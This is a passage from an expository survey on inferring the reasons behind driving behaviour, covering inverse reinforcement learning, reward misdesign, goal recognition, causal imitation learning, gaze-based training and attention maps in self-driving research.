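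Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann identify a deeper problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how well she pursues it, and recordings show only the result of the two together. We can add a number $\beta$ for how rational the driver is:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, r(\tau)\big)$$

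Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $r$ leaves every probability unchanged, so a driver who wants to protect pedestrians and usually succeeds is indistinguishable from one who wants to endanger them and reliably picks the wrong action. Removing the bump doesn't help, because these two drivers would behave identically at every crosswalk. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a general preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, since absurd combinations of goals and planning can be about as simple as the true one.

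The second driver is far-fetched, but the same problem comes up in more ordinary cases. Suppose a driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle that she looked at and then forgot, as some drivers did in the University of Nottingham study. Because the motorcycle is in the recording, standard IRL assumes that she took it into account, and so it will underestimate how much she cares about motorcyclists. To infer her goals correctly, the program would need information about what she believed, which the car's path doesn't contain.

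### Inferred rewards in use

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng applied IRL to a simple driving simulator in 2004. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) reports that their method reproduced several driving styles demonstrated by the expert. They avoided the ambiguity by not trying to find the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a policy that matches the expert's average features gets as much reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. This is a good reason to trust the driving, but it doesn't show why the expert drove that way.

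Ziebart's team first applied the maximum-entropy method to route choice, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Route choice suits IRL because a city offers many routes that differ in length, road type and number of turns, and these features don't always occur together. Most learned policies, however, leave route choice to a navigation system.

IRL was first used to drive a real car in traffic in 2022. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner from the self-driving company Motional. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 paths along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter then removes any path that would be dangerous if the car followed it for one second and then braked. A small neural network with about 88,700 parameters,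 the only learned part of the planner, scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the best one. Because the list of paths is short, the sum in the maximum-entropy formula is easy to calculate.

The team trained the network on about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas, after removing scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic. The table compares DriveIRL in closed-loop simulation with a standard hand-written car-following model and with holding a constant speed. The last column is a distance measure that also penalizes differences in heading.

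| Planner | Collision rate (%) | Tailgating rate (%) | Deviation from the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.35 |
| Hand-written following model | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 16.1 | 16.6 | 3.96 |

The car was tested on the Las Vegas Strip with a trained operator at the wheel. Without the filter, it drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The operator took over in areas where this was mandatory and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and every takeover was mandatory. These distances are short, but the tests show that an inferred reward can be good enough for driving in heavy traffic.

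The reward is a less convincing account of the drivers' reasons. It has six inputs, including time to collision, the distance and speed of the road user ahead, and the speed limit. Time to collision is calculated on the assumption that pedestrians keep their current velocity. In the calculation, a pedestrian standing at the kerb therefore never crosses the car's path, and probably none of the six inputs would show that she is about to. If the human drivers slowed for such people, the network could account for it only through some other input. One of those other inputs includes the car's own motion over the past second, which could allow the same shortcut as ChauffeurNet's trail of dots. IRL can attribute behaviour only to considerations that somebody has included as features.

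### Limited foresight

People look only a limited distance ahead, and how far depends on the situation, whereas standard IRL assumes they add up reward over the whole future. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) try to account for this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. In their model, several planners share one reward but look different distances ahead, and another network sets each planner's weight in each situation.

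The researchers tested it on recordings of people playing two road games. In one, 52 players crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 players overtook cars on a highway. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the player's in episodes held out of training.

| Model | Crossing (%) | Overtaking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| IRL with variable foresight | 64.7 | 71.8 |
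| Behaviour cloning | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Variable foresight helped in both games, so the standard assumption about planning was reducing accuracy. Behaviour cloning, which infers no goals, still predicted the players best. On the highway, a simple rule based on time to collision did as well as behaviour cloning. A reward would be more useful than a copied policy if it predicted what players would do under changed conditions. The held-out episodes came from the same two games, so they don't test this.

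The two versions of IRL inferred fairly similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game. Rewards from repeated training runs of the same version were about as closely correlated. Changing the assumption about foresight seems to have affected the predicted behaviour more than the inferred goals, although both versions could be wrong about the goals in the same way.

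The learned rewards also don't directly show which actions the players preferred. In the crossing game, moving forward earned more immediate reward than standing still in all ten types of situation that the researchers examined, yet the players stood still more often in six of them. A player can want to get across and still wait, because stepping out now would lead to a collision later. Explaining the wait therefore requires both the reward and the player's expectations about the cars.

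### Rewards that people write by hand

A developer could avoid all of this by writing the reward herself, since she presumably knows what good driving is. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers with hand-written rewards and found serious mistakes in most of them. They examined ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail to calculate the total reward for a trip.

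The simplest check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

For example, suppose one reward gives 10 points for arriving, and another gives 1 point for each tenth of the route. Every trip that reaches the destination earns 10 points under both, so recordings of successful trips can't distinguish the two rewards. But under the second, a car that crashes halfway has already earned 5 points, so it scores higher than a car that stays parked if the penalty for crashing is less than 5 points.

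A further check asks how much risk a reward permits. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, there is some probability of success $p$ at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

With 0 points for staying parked, 10 for success and −90 for a crash, $p$ is 0.9. A car that crashes on almost one trip in ten would then score better on average than a parked car. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score better than a parked car. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

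One practical argument for lenient penalties is that a learner penalized heavily for every crash may learn that it is safest never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the developer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits instead of outcomes. For example, some penalized lane changes, which would discourage the car from moving away from an erratic driver. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably.

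These mistakes are a good argument for learning from people who already drive well. They also suggest that even experts in the subject, with time to think, find it hard to state what they care about when driving. But an inferred reward needs the same checks. Skilled drivers almost never crash, so their recordings show that they want to avoid crashes but not how large the penalty for one should be. DriveIRL uses a hand-written filter for obvious dangers and learning for matters like how much room to leave.

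### Working out where another car is going

IRL treats the driver's priorities as unknown, whereas inverse planning usually assumes they are known and tries to find her destination or immediate aim. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) uses inverse planning in IGP2, a system that predicts what other vehicles will do before planning its own path.

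For each place another vehicle might be heading, IGP2 plans the best path there from where the system first saw the vehicle. It then plans a second path that starts with what the vehicle has actually done and continues to the same place as well as possible. If the second path is much worse than the first, the vehicle probably isn't going there. In symbols, with $\hat r$ for the reward of the best path and $\bar r$ for the reward of the path that includes the observed driving,

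$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{observed path}) \;\propto\; \exp(\bar r - \hat r)\; P(\text{goal})$$

Suppose a car ahead moves into the right lane and slows down. If it is going straight on, this earns it 3 units less reward than the best path would. If it is taking the next exit, the difference is only 0.2 units. With equal prior probabilities, the chance that it is taking the exit is about 94%.

In simulation, goal recognition let IGP2 use gaps that a more cautious planner would have missed. At one junction, an oncoming car slowed to a stop, which would make sense only if it was waiting to turn. IGP2 predicted that the car would stay there, and completed the manoeuvre in 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 12.9 for a planner that always waited for the road to clear. In another scenario, a car stopped short of a queue, which none of its possible destinations could explain. IGP2 inferred that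 it was letting others in, which is a reason in the ordinary sense.

Planning around an inferred goal is safer if the planner also considers that the inference may be wrong. A version of the planner that used only the most probable goal was sometimes faster. But when another car slowed as if to exit or stop and then suddenly drove straight on, this version collided in 2% to 3% of tests, while the full system had no collisions.

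The other vehicles in these tests were programs that followed simple rules to pursue goals from a known list. Human drivers may be going somewhere that isn't on the list, or may have missed their exit. Albrecht and colleagues name irrational human biases as a problem for future work, along with hazards that the other driver can see and the planner can't. At the crosswalk, a car following this driver might detect her braking but have its view of the pedestrian blocked, so it could infer that she was stopping but not why.

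### From goals to explanations

The same machinery can explain the planner's own actions. An earlier method, *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022), built causal explanations on IGP2, and Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed the idea further in a system called CEMA. When a passenger asks about an action, CEMA goes through these steps:

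1. It goes back to a moment before the action.
2. It simulates many ways in which events could have continued from there. The researchers used 100.
3. It separates the simulations in which the car took the action from those in which it didn't.
4. To find the purpose, it compares the average reward in the two groups, one component at a time. The components include travel time, collisions and how sharply the car accelerates.
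5. To find the outside causes, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the action from what other vehicles did, and ranks their behaviour by its weight in that model.

For example, if a passenger asks why the car is about to change lanes, CEMA answers that this will decrease the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why again, it adds that the vehicle ahead will be slower. CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in the four scenarios tested, and it still found the main causes in a 20-vehicle version of one scenario.

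CEMA has an advantage over the explanations that vision-language-action models write, because the planner it explains chooses actions by simulating the future and adding up those reward components. A statement about travel time therefore refers to something the planner used. The same comparison applied to a policy trained by behaviour cloning would show only what an action tends to achieve, which may not be why the policy chose it. For example, slowing at the crosswalk reduces the risk of hitting the pedestrian even if the policy slowed for the bump.

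The search for outside causes could be more useful with a learned policy, because someone could run that policy in the simulated worlds and see what its actions depend on. But the search can only find causes that vary between simulations, and CEMA varies what other vehicles do, not the road. If the bump is present in all 100 simulations, CEMA can't measure its effect, and it has no feature for the bump anyway.

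### What people want from an explanation

The researchers asked 54 participants to explain the car's behaviour in their own words, then asked 200 others to rate CEMA's explanations alongside the best-rated human ones. CEMA's ratings were at least as high. When the researchers didn't mark which explanations were CEMA's, participants rated the human ones slightly lower. Participants who had seen the explanations also reported somewhat more trust in autonomous vehicles. More trust is good only if it is justified, and the study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the car would do.

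*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examined which kinds of explanation people give and prefer. The researchers asked 54 participants to describe a blue car's actions in 14 short animations, explain why it took those actions to reach its goal, explain what influenced it, and describe a change that would have made it act differently. A separate group of 382 people rated all of the answers except the plain descriptions.

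People mentioned purposes even when nobody asked for them. Phrases such as "waited for the pedestrians to cross" or "in order to" appeared in 38% of the plain descriptions. The best predictor of how highly people rated an explanation's quality, and of how much it helped them judge when to trust the car, was how much it seemed to concern the car's goals or intentions. Descriptions of what would have changed the car's behaviour got lower ratings, although they were longer on average.

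Half of the writers believed that the car was self-driving, while the other half read only that it was a car. This difference had no detectable effect on the ratings or on how much the explanations seemed to concern goals. People apparently explain a self-driving car much as they explain one with a human driver. The evidence on how people receive such explanations is narrower, because every question about quality referred to a self-driving car.

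In one animation, which resembles the crosswalk example, the car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. One explanation, that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, scored 4.8 out of 5. The raters were watching an animation and not the output of a driving policy, so they could not know whether this was true, and their ratings measured plausibility. A developer who trained a policy to earn such ratings would reward it for mentioning good purposes.

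The less popular kind of explanation may be more useful to an investigator. She can test the claim "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" by removing the pedestrians. The paper also reviews earlier studies of simpler systems, in which people who read such explanations became better at predicting what the system would do. A good explanation for passengers could therefore state the purpose first, as long as someone has tested the matching claim about what would have changed the car's behaviour.

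### When an inferred reward is the driver's reason

For Davidson, a reason has two parts, an attitude and a belief. An inferred reward corresponds roughly to the attitude, such as wanting to avoid endangering pedestrians. The belief, such as that someone is about to cross, usually comes from the recording and not from the driver. If she didn't notice the pedestrian, the reward may describe her general priorities correctly and still give the wrong explanation of why she slowed this time.

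A reward can also predict driving without describing anything the driver has in mind. Researchers could fit a reward to her steering, with weights for heading and lane position, and use it to predict how she turns the wheel back during a lane change. If she sincerely denies turning it back, those weights describe a skill and not a reason. For a weight to describe a reason, she must have been aware of the feature it applies to and able to act on it, and the weight must predict what she does when that feature is present without the others that usually accompany it.

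In DriveIRL, the inferred reward is the score that selects the car's path, so it explains the car's behaviour whether or not it resembles anything in a driver's mind. The score is still hard to interpret. It is a sum of six parts, one for each input, but the network adjusts each part based on the others, so a low score for time to collision may partly reflect the speed of the car ahead.

Drivers' reports are least reliable about what would have changed an action. IRL can estimate this if the recordings vary enough, so researchers could check the reports and the IRL results against each other. For example, they could fit a reward to a driver's simulator runs with and without the pedestrian and the bump, and compare it with what she says as she approaches each crosswalk. If she says she is letting someone cross and the fitted penalty attaches to the pedestrian, they have good evidence of her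 reason. If the penalty attaches to the bump, they should rely on it rather than her report to predict her driving, and ask her again about the pedestrian.

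## Giving the learner information about what caused the expert's action

If every recorded crosswalk with a waiting pedestrian also has a speed bump, neither behaviour cloning nor IRL can determine whether the driver slowed for the pedestrian or the bump. Researchers can add the missing information without asking the driver to explain her actions. They can track her eyes, let her mark the objects that matter, or build pairs of scenes that differ only in the supposed cause. But these methods help only when the policy can observe the cause, which is not always possible.

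### A tail light missing from the recording

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a policy that learns from drone recordings of a highway. The drone captures the speeds and positions of a car and the one in front of it, but not the front car's tail light. The driver behind sees the light and uses it to decide when to slow. As a causal graph, where an arrow means that one thing influences another, this looks as follows:

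$$\begin{array}{ccccc} & & L & & \\ & \swarrow & & \searrow & \\ X & & \longrightarrow & & Y \\ & \nwarrow & & \nearrow & \\ & & Z & & \end{array}$$

Here $X$ is the driver's acceleration, $L$ the tail light, $Z$ the recorded speeds and positions, and $Y$ how well the driving turns out, which nobody records. ($Z$ can also influence $L$, but that doesn't change the argument.)

In a toy version where every variable is 0 or 1, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever $Z$ is. The driver always responds to it correctly, so $Y$ is always 1. A policy that copies how often she takes each action for a given $Z$ matches her frequencies, but its actions are unrelated to the light, so its average outcome is 0.5. More recordings wouldn't help, because the policy already matches everything they contain.

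To find out whether copying can work, we delete the arrows leading out of $X$. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome must come from something other than the action's effects. Copying can match the expert's performance if some set of variables $\mathbf{Z}$ that the learner observes blocks every such connection:

$$(Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X \mid \mathbf{Z}) \ \text{ in the graph without the arrows out of } X$$

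The symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of". Zhang's team prove that this condition, which they call the π-backdoor criterion, is sufficient and necessary. If it holds, the policy should copy $P(x \mid \mathbf{z})$. Otherwise, the graph alone can't guarantee that any policy will match the expert, although the frequencies in the recordings sometimes make it possible to find one that does.

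The tail-light case fails because the path $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$ remains and the learner can't observe $L$. It would pass if there were no arrow from $L$ to $Y$, for example if drivers eased off slightly at any tail light but this made no difference to how well the driving turned out. The only remaining connection would then run through $Z$, which the drone records, so the policy would do as well as the driver. But the policy would not be responding to the light, so her reason for slowing would not explain why it slows. The theory is about matching performance, so it allows this.

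Extra inputs can also do harm here. In a simulation based on highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues gave the learner an input showing whether a car to the left was braking. The hidden tail light and the weather both influenced that car's braking, and the weather also influenced the outcome. Without this input, the copy's distribution of outcomes was almost identical to the expert's (a distance of 0.0018). With it, the distance was 0.2937. If the car on the left brakes in good weather, the tail light becomes a more likely explanation, so including the braking as an input creates a misleading connection between the light and the weather. This input misleads because it has two hidden causes, unlike the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example, which was an effect of the driver's own braking.

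### Missing sensors and later corrections

A learner can sometimes match an expert despite lacking one of her senses. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who hears car horns and a learner that has no microphone. If the learner's cameras show all the surrounding cars that determine when the horns sound, it can work out what the driver would have heard and match her performance. Without side cameras, its average outcome in the paper's toy example falls from 1 to 0.5.

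The paper also extends the condition to a series of actions. The test starts with the last action and works backwards, assuming at each step that the copy makes all later decisions. An action passes if it meets the earlier condition, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the later actions have happened.

Suppose a driver hears on the radio that the left lane is closed ahead and moves right early. A copy without a radio has to guess which lane to take. Its guess doesn't matter if it can still change lanes when it sees the cones and it then uses them to choose its lane. It shouldn't just stay in its current lane, even though the driver's current lane predicted her next one very well. In simulations of a case with this structure, Kumor and colleagues found that the copy's average gap from the expert was 0.04% when it used the right inputs and 0.26% when it used everything it could observe.

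Someone has to supply the causal graph, which Pfrommer and colleagues call a strong assumption. Some influences also matter only in certain circumstances. A speed limit, for instance, makes little difference to a driver stuck in a queue. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends the theory to such cases. In the crosswalk example, the graph needs an arrow from the pedestrian to the driver's braking and none from the bump. Anyone who can draw that graph already knows why she braked, so the practical problem is finding out which arrows to draw.

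### Training on the driver's gaze

Recording a driver's gaze takes no extra effort from her, since she looks around anyway. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA on a desktop monitor with an eye tracker underneath. The 200 drives covered ten kinds of task that they thought were especially likely to lead to causal confusion.

They first turn the gaze points into a mask, which is a map of the image with high values where the driver looked:

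$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\; \mathcal{N}\big([x_{i+j},\, y_{i+j}],\ \gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|} I\big)$$

Each term is a round blur centred on the point where she looked $j$ frames before or after the current one. More distant frames count less and have wider blurs. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the setting used for driving, a glance five frames away counts about a third as much as one in the current frame. Later frames are useful because her eyes may take a moment to reach something important.

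Training then adds a gaze term to the ordinary behaviour cloning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \big\rVert^2$$

The part of the network that processes the image is $\psi$, and $\phi$ converts its output into a map of where in the image it is most active. $N$ is the number of images, $M$ the size of the mask, and $g_i$ the mask rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The added term penalizes the network for being active where the driver didn't look, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy doesn't need gaze data after training.

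This raised the driving score, which combines measures like route completion and collisions, by 8.2% over behaviour cloning on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new ones. The 76% in the paper's abstract is how much larger this gain was than the next best method's. That method, from a 2024 driving study by Biswas and colleagues, gives the network two altered copies of each image, one with the supposed causes blurred and one with everything else blurred. It trains the network to treat the original more like the copy with the causes still sharp. The CARLA comparison used one trained model per method, and Codevilla's team had found that a different random seed alone could change how a policy drove.

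The researchers also repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiment of printing the previous action on the screen of Atari games. This is close to an ideal case for gaze, since players have no reason to look at the printed number. Across 15 games, gaze training improved on behaviour cloning by an average of 27.1% with the number on the screen and 13.0% without it. The results for individual games varied widely:

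| Game | Cloning, normal screen | Cloning, previous action printed | Gaze training, previous action printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 506 | 406 | 568 |
| Demon Attack | 734 | 263 | 437 |
| Road Runner | 13,118 | 9,177 | 9,166 |
| UpNDown | 5,662 | 4,270 | 4,274 |

Gaze training more than offset the performance lost to the printed number in Seaquest, but it recovered essentially none of the loss in Road Runner and UpNDown.

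Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy will ignore misleading inputs if the expert's gaze does not depend on them and the network's encoding of the image can be recovered from the gaze map alone. But a policy that met the second condition would probably drive badly. A gaze map can show that the driver looked at a traffic light, but not what colour it was. To drive well, the network therefore has to keep more information than the map contains, and some of it may be misleading.

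The researchers also acknowledge that their method isn't designed for policies that repeat the expert's last action. A mask over the image can't reduce the network's reliance on a speed reading, because that reading isn't in the image.

### Whether looking at something makes it a reason

At the crosswalk, the driver probably looks at the pedestrian, and she may also look at the bump to steer over it. A gaze mask doesn't distinguish something she slowed for from something she merely noticed. Even if she looks only at the pedestrian, the central blur may also cover a nearby bump, because its standard deviation is 30 pixels in an image 320 pixels wide.

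Evidence on drivers' gaze gives further reasons for caution. Drivers may look at the inside edge of a bend only because they intend to pass near it, and they can respond to the near edge of the road without looking directly at it. Banayeeanzade's team accept that even experts sometimes look at irrelevant things.

The equipment may matter too. Their drivers had to look only at the monitor, and the policy received a single forward view. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) studies how the demonstration device affects where people look during the same pick-and-place tasks. *GazeAct* (2026), also on robot arms, transfers each gaze point from the view the operator was watching to the policy's other camera views. A similar method might be useful for cars with side and rear cameras, although a driver's glance at a mirror would be harder to transfer.

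Some systems replace the driver's gaze with a judgement about where she should look. *FocusDrive* (2026) uses a program and a vision-language model to select important objects, and people review the selection. The planner then refers to those parts of the image as it reasons toward an action. These labels don't require an eye tracker, but they are again an outsider's inference about what matters.

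Gaze training also produces a map of the network's activity, which its developers present as a way to see what the policy attends to. In one example, the map highlights an approaching bicycle as the car waits to turn. But the network was trained to produce maps that resemble human gaze, so a plausible map is only weak evidence that the bicycle made the car wait. A better test would be to remove the bicycle and see whether the car still waits.

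### Letting teachers mark what matters

A teacher can point to the relevant objects instead of leaving a program to infer them from her gaze. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues developed a way to do this for robot arms in *CIVIL* (2025). In their main example, a person guides a robot's arm to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. If the bowl is always 20 centimetres to the left of the cup, "go to the cup" and "go 20 centimetres to the right of the bowl" fit every demonstration equally well.

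Before demonstrating, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects, which took people less than 15 seconds in a coffee-making task. She can also name objects as she works, for example by saying "pick up the cup". This is still speech, but she only has to say which objects matter, not why she acted. Training then has two phases:

1. A program finds the marked and named objects in each image and blacks out everything else. The network learns to imitate the teacher from these masked images. Part of its internal description of the scene also has to match the positions of the markers.
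2. A second network receives the full images, with the markers painted out, and learns to produce the same internal description. The robot can then work without markers or instructions.

The researchers compared this with five alternatives, including plain behaviour cloning. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a block from anywhere on a table after seeing it only at the left and right. They report that robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with the alternatives, both in simulation and on a real arm, particularly in situations that weren't in the training data. When people had equal time to teach with each method, the robots also learned the task better from marked demonstrations, and people generally found the markers and instructions intuitive.

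The second phase could reintroduce the original confusion. The second network's input includes the bowl again, and if the bowl is always beside the cup, the network can estimate the cup's position from the bowl. Dai and colleagues expect the network to focus on the marked regions, but its loss doesn't require that. Their optional "play data" would help because it adds scenes with the objects in new positions. The teacher marks or names what matters in these scenes but doesn't have to demonstrate the task again.

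The method also assumes that people know what matters and act only on that. This is reasonable for picking up a cup but less so for driving, where people can't describe much of their own skill. If the driver named only the pedestrian, the mask would black out the road she was steering by. Drivers also can't put stickers on passing traffic, so they would have to say what matters aloud, and giving a commentary slows people's responses to hazards.

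### Scenes with and without the pedestrian

A researcher can also add or remove the supposed cause and train the policy on both versions. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) rebuild real nuScenes recordings as 3D scenes. They give each scene a vehicle that blocks the view and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it. A paired control scene has the same street and vehicle but no pedestrian.

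The expert is a program that slows before reaching the blocking vehicle in both scenes. If a pedestrian appears, it stops and waits for the path to clear before driving on; otherwise it keeps going. The policy learns from both scenes by imitation, along with ordinary driving data. After each round, the researchers measure how often the policy fails at different levels of difficulty and generate more examples at the levels where it fails most often. They built 500 pairs for the first round and 400 for each later one.

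The table shows open-loop test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after five rounds. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, and LAW is a planner without a language model.

| Policy | Avoids collision | Slows before the vehicle | Brakes further for the pedestrian | Progress with no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before | 0.261 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.751 |
| AutoVLA, after | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.115 | 0.914 |
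| ReCogDrive, before | 0.390 | 0.297 | 0.045 | 0.884 |
| ReCogDrive, after | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.185 | 0.733 |
| LAW, before | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.113 |
| LAW, after | 0.791 | 0.872 | 0.550 | 0.872 |

After training, both vision-language-action models avoided many more collisions, but mostly because they learned to slow for the blocking vehicle. That vehicle is in both versions of the scene, so slowing for it isn't a response to the pedestrian. When the pedestrian appeared, they braked only slightly more than they had before training. LAW began with the best collision score because it hardly moved. After training, it collided more often but was much better at braking for the pedestrian.

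The control scenes were essential. When the researchers trained ReCogDrive without them, its collision score rose to 0.944, compared with 0.751 for a version with the controls and the same amount of training. But choosing by collision score alone would have meant choosing the worse policy, because the version without controls braked indiscriminately and its progress on empty streets fell from 0.669 to 0.224.

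Open-loop gains did not always carry over to closed-loop driving. AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 36% of simulated runs before the open-loop training and 75% after it. Two further rounds of closed-loop training reduced this to 12%. On a test track with a pedestrian dummy, ReCogDrive got past safely in one of five runs before training, four of five after the open-loop rounds, and two of five with closed-loop training. With so few test-track runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

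A policy trained on only one kind of pair can also still rely on a wrong cause. Suppose researchers build pairs for the speed bump crosswalk by removing only the pedestrian. A policy that slows for any bump would fail on half the scenes, but one that slows only for a pedestrian and a bump together would fit them all. To rule out that second policy, the researchers also need a scene with the pedestrian and no bump. Similarly, the pedestrians that Luo and colleagues insert always come from behind a vehicle, so their pairs alone can't teach a policy to brake for a pedestrian in the open.

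### Cost, assumptions and unnoticed causes

| Information | Main cost | Assumption about the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | An eye tracker during the recorded drives | She looks at what she acts on, and not at misleading things |
| Marked objects | A few seconds of marking, plus speech during the task | She knows everything that matters and marks or names it |
| Paired scenes | Rebuilding each scene and providing a good demonstration for both versions | She acts correctly in both versions |

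Gaze is probably the easiest to collect at scale, because it doesn't interrupt the driver. It may not be needed for every drive, since in two Atari games the method still worked reasonably well when only 20% of the demonstrations had gaze data. Marking is easy for a robot on a kitchen counter but impractical in traffic. Paired scenes take the most work to build, but researchers can reuse a rebuilt street many times.

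The methods also differ in how they handle a possible cause that nobody thought of. Paired scenes work best if that cause is misleading, such as an unusual building near every recorded crosswalk. The building appears both with and without the pedestrian, so it can't predict whether the expert will stop. This works even if nobody noticed the building. Gaze training discourages the policy from using the building if the driver didn't look at it. Masking removes the building from the first phase of training, though it can return in the second.

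These methods have more trouble with a real cause that nobody thought of. Suppose the driver brakes more gently when a cyclist is riding beside her. Gaze data can reveal his influence if she looks at him and he is in the camera's view. Masking would remove him unless she named him. Paired scenes would teach the policy about him only if somebody varied whether he was there. If the real cause is a lorry behind the car and the policy has only a front camera, none of these methods can make the policy respond to it. Like the tail light in the drone recordings, the unseen lorry affects both how hard the driver brakes and whether braking that hard is safe.

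Paired scenes seem to be the best choice when researchers already suspect a particular cause, and gaze recordings could help them decide which causes to test. If a driver looks at both the pedestrian and the bump, researchers could remove each in turn in a simulator to see which one she slows for, then train the policy on the same runs. Luo's team didn't need to find out what their expert responds to because they wrote the expert program themselves. Their policies learn what the researchers think a driver should respond to, which may make the policies safer but doesn't connect their braking to any human driver's reasons.

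## Finding the causes of action inside a trained policy

Many driving policies output only a path, with no stated reason to check. An engineer can still read every number the network computes between the camera image and the path, change any of them, and rerun the network. Finding out what the numbers represent is harder.

### Attention maps

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) trained a network to predict steering from one front camera. The network divides the image into a 10-by-20 grid and gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies its description of each cell by that cell's weight before it computes the steering. Colouring the image by weight produces an attention map, which is bright where the weights are high.

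A bright patch in an attention map is weak evidence that this part of the image affected the steering. It shows only that information from there reached the next stage of the network, which may have ignored it. For example, Kim and Canny's network attends to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. It has to pass on anything that might be a sign so that later layers can determine whether it is one.

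They therefore filter the map:

1. A program scatters 500 points over a short series of frames, with more points where attention is high.
2. A clustering algorithm groups nearby points into blobs.
3. The program blacks out one blob in the original image and runs the network again.
4. If the prediction gets worse, the blob stays on the map. Otherwise the program removes it.

On two of the three sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the blobs that an unfiltered map highlighted were spurious, meaning they made no useful difference to the steering.

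The filter can discard causes of the network's errors, because its fourth step measures how well the network predicts the human driver's steering rather than how much the network's own steering changes. If a patch of shadow pulls the network's steering away from the driver's, covering the shadow improves the prediction, so the filter discards the shadow even though it affected the steering. Comparing the network's steering before and after covering the shadow would avoid this.

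Covering one blob at a time can also miss redundant causes. If two pedestrians are waiting, the network's output may not change when only one is covered. The network never saw black patches in training, so it may react to the patch itself. Because this network controls only the steering, the test could not have shown why a car slowed at a crosswalk.

### Training for clearer maps

Attention maps can also be hard to read. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet and got maps that it calls "vague and verbose". Mirzaie and Rosenhahn try to prevent this during training by adding a diversity loss. Their network produces many feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where one learned pattern is active. They rescale each map so that its values add up to 1, then multiply it by how active it is compared with the most active map. With $\hat s^{\,l}_{ij}$ for the result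 in map $l$ at position $(i,j)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_{l}\ \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}$$

The loss counts only the strongest map at each position. For two equally active maps, it is −1 if both concentrate on the same cell and −2 if they concentrate on different cells. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the maps toward different parts of the image.

With this loss, the car's driving score on a set of CARLA routes rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100, and the share of the route it completed rose from 88% to 98%. It ran fewer red lights but more stop signs, 0.14 per kilometre instead of 0.09. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn explain that the simulator counts a stop if the car slows to 2 metres per second in the right area, and that the original policy often met this condition just because it was slow and hesitant. The original policy's better record therefore probably had little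 to do with responding to stop signs.

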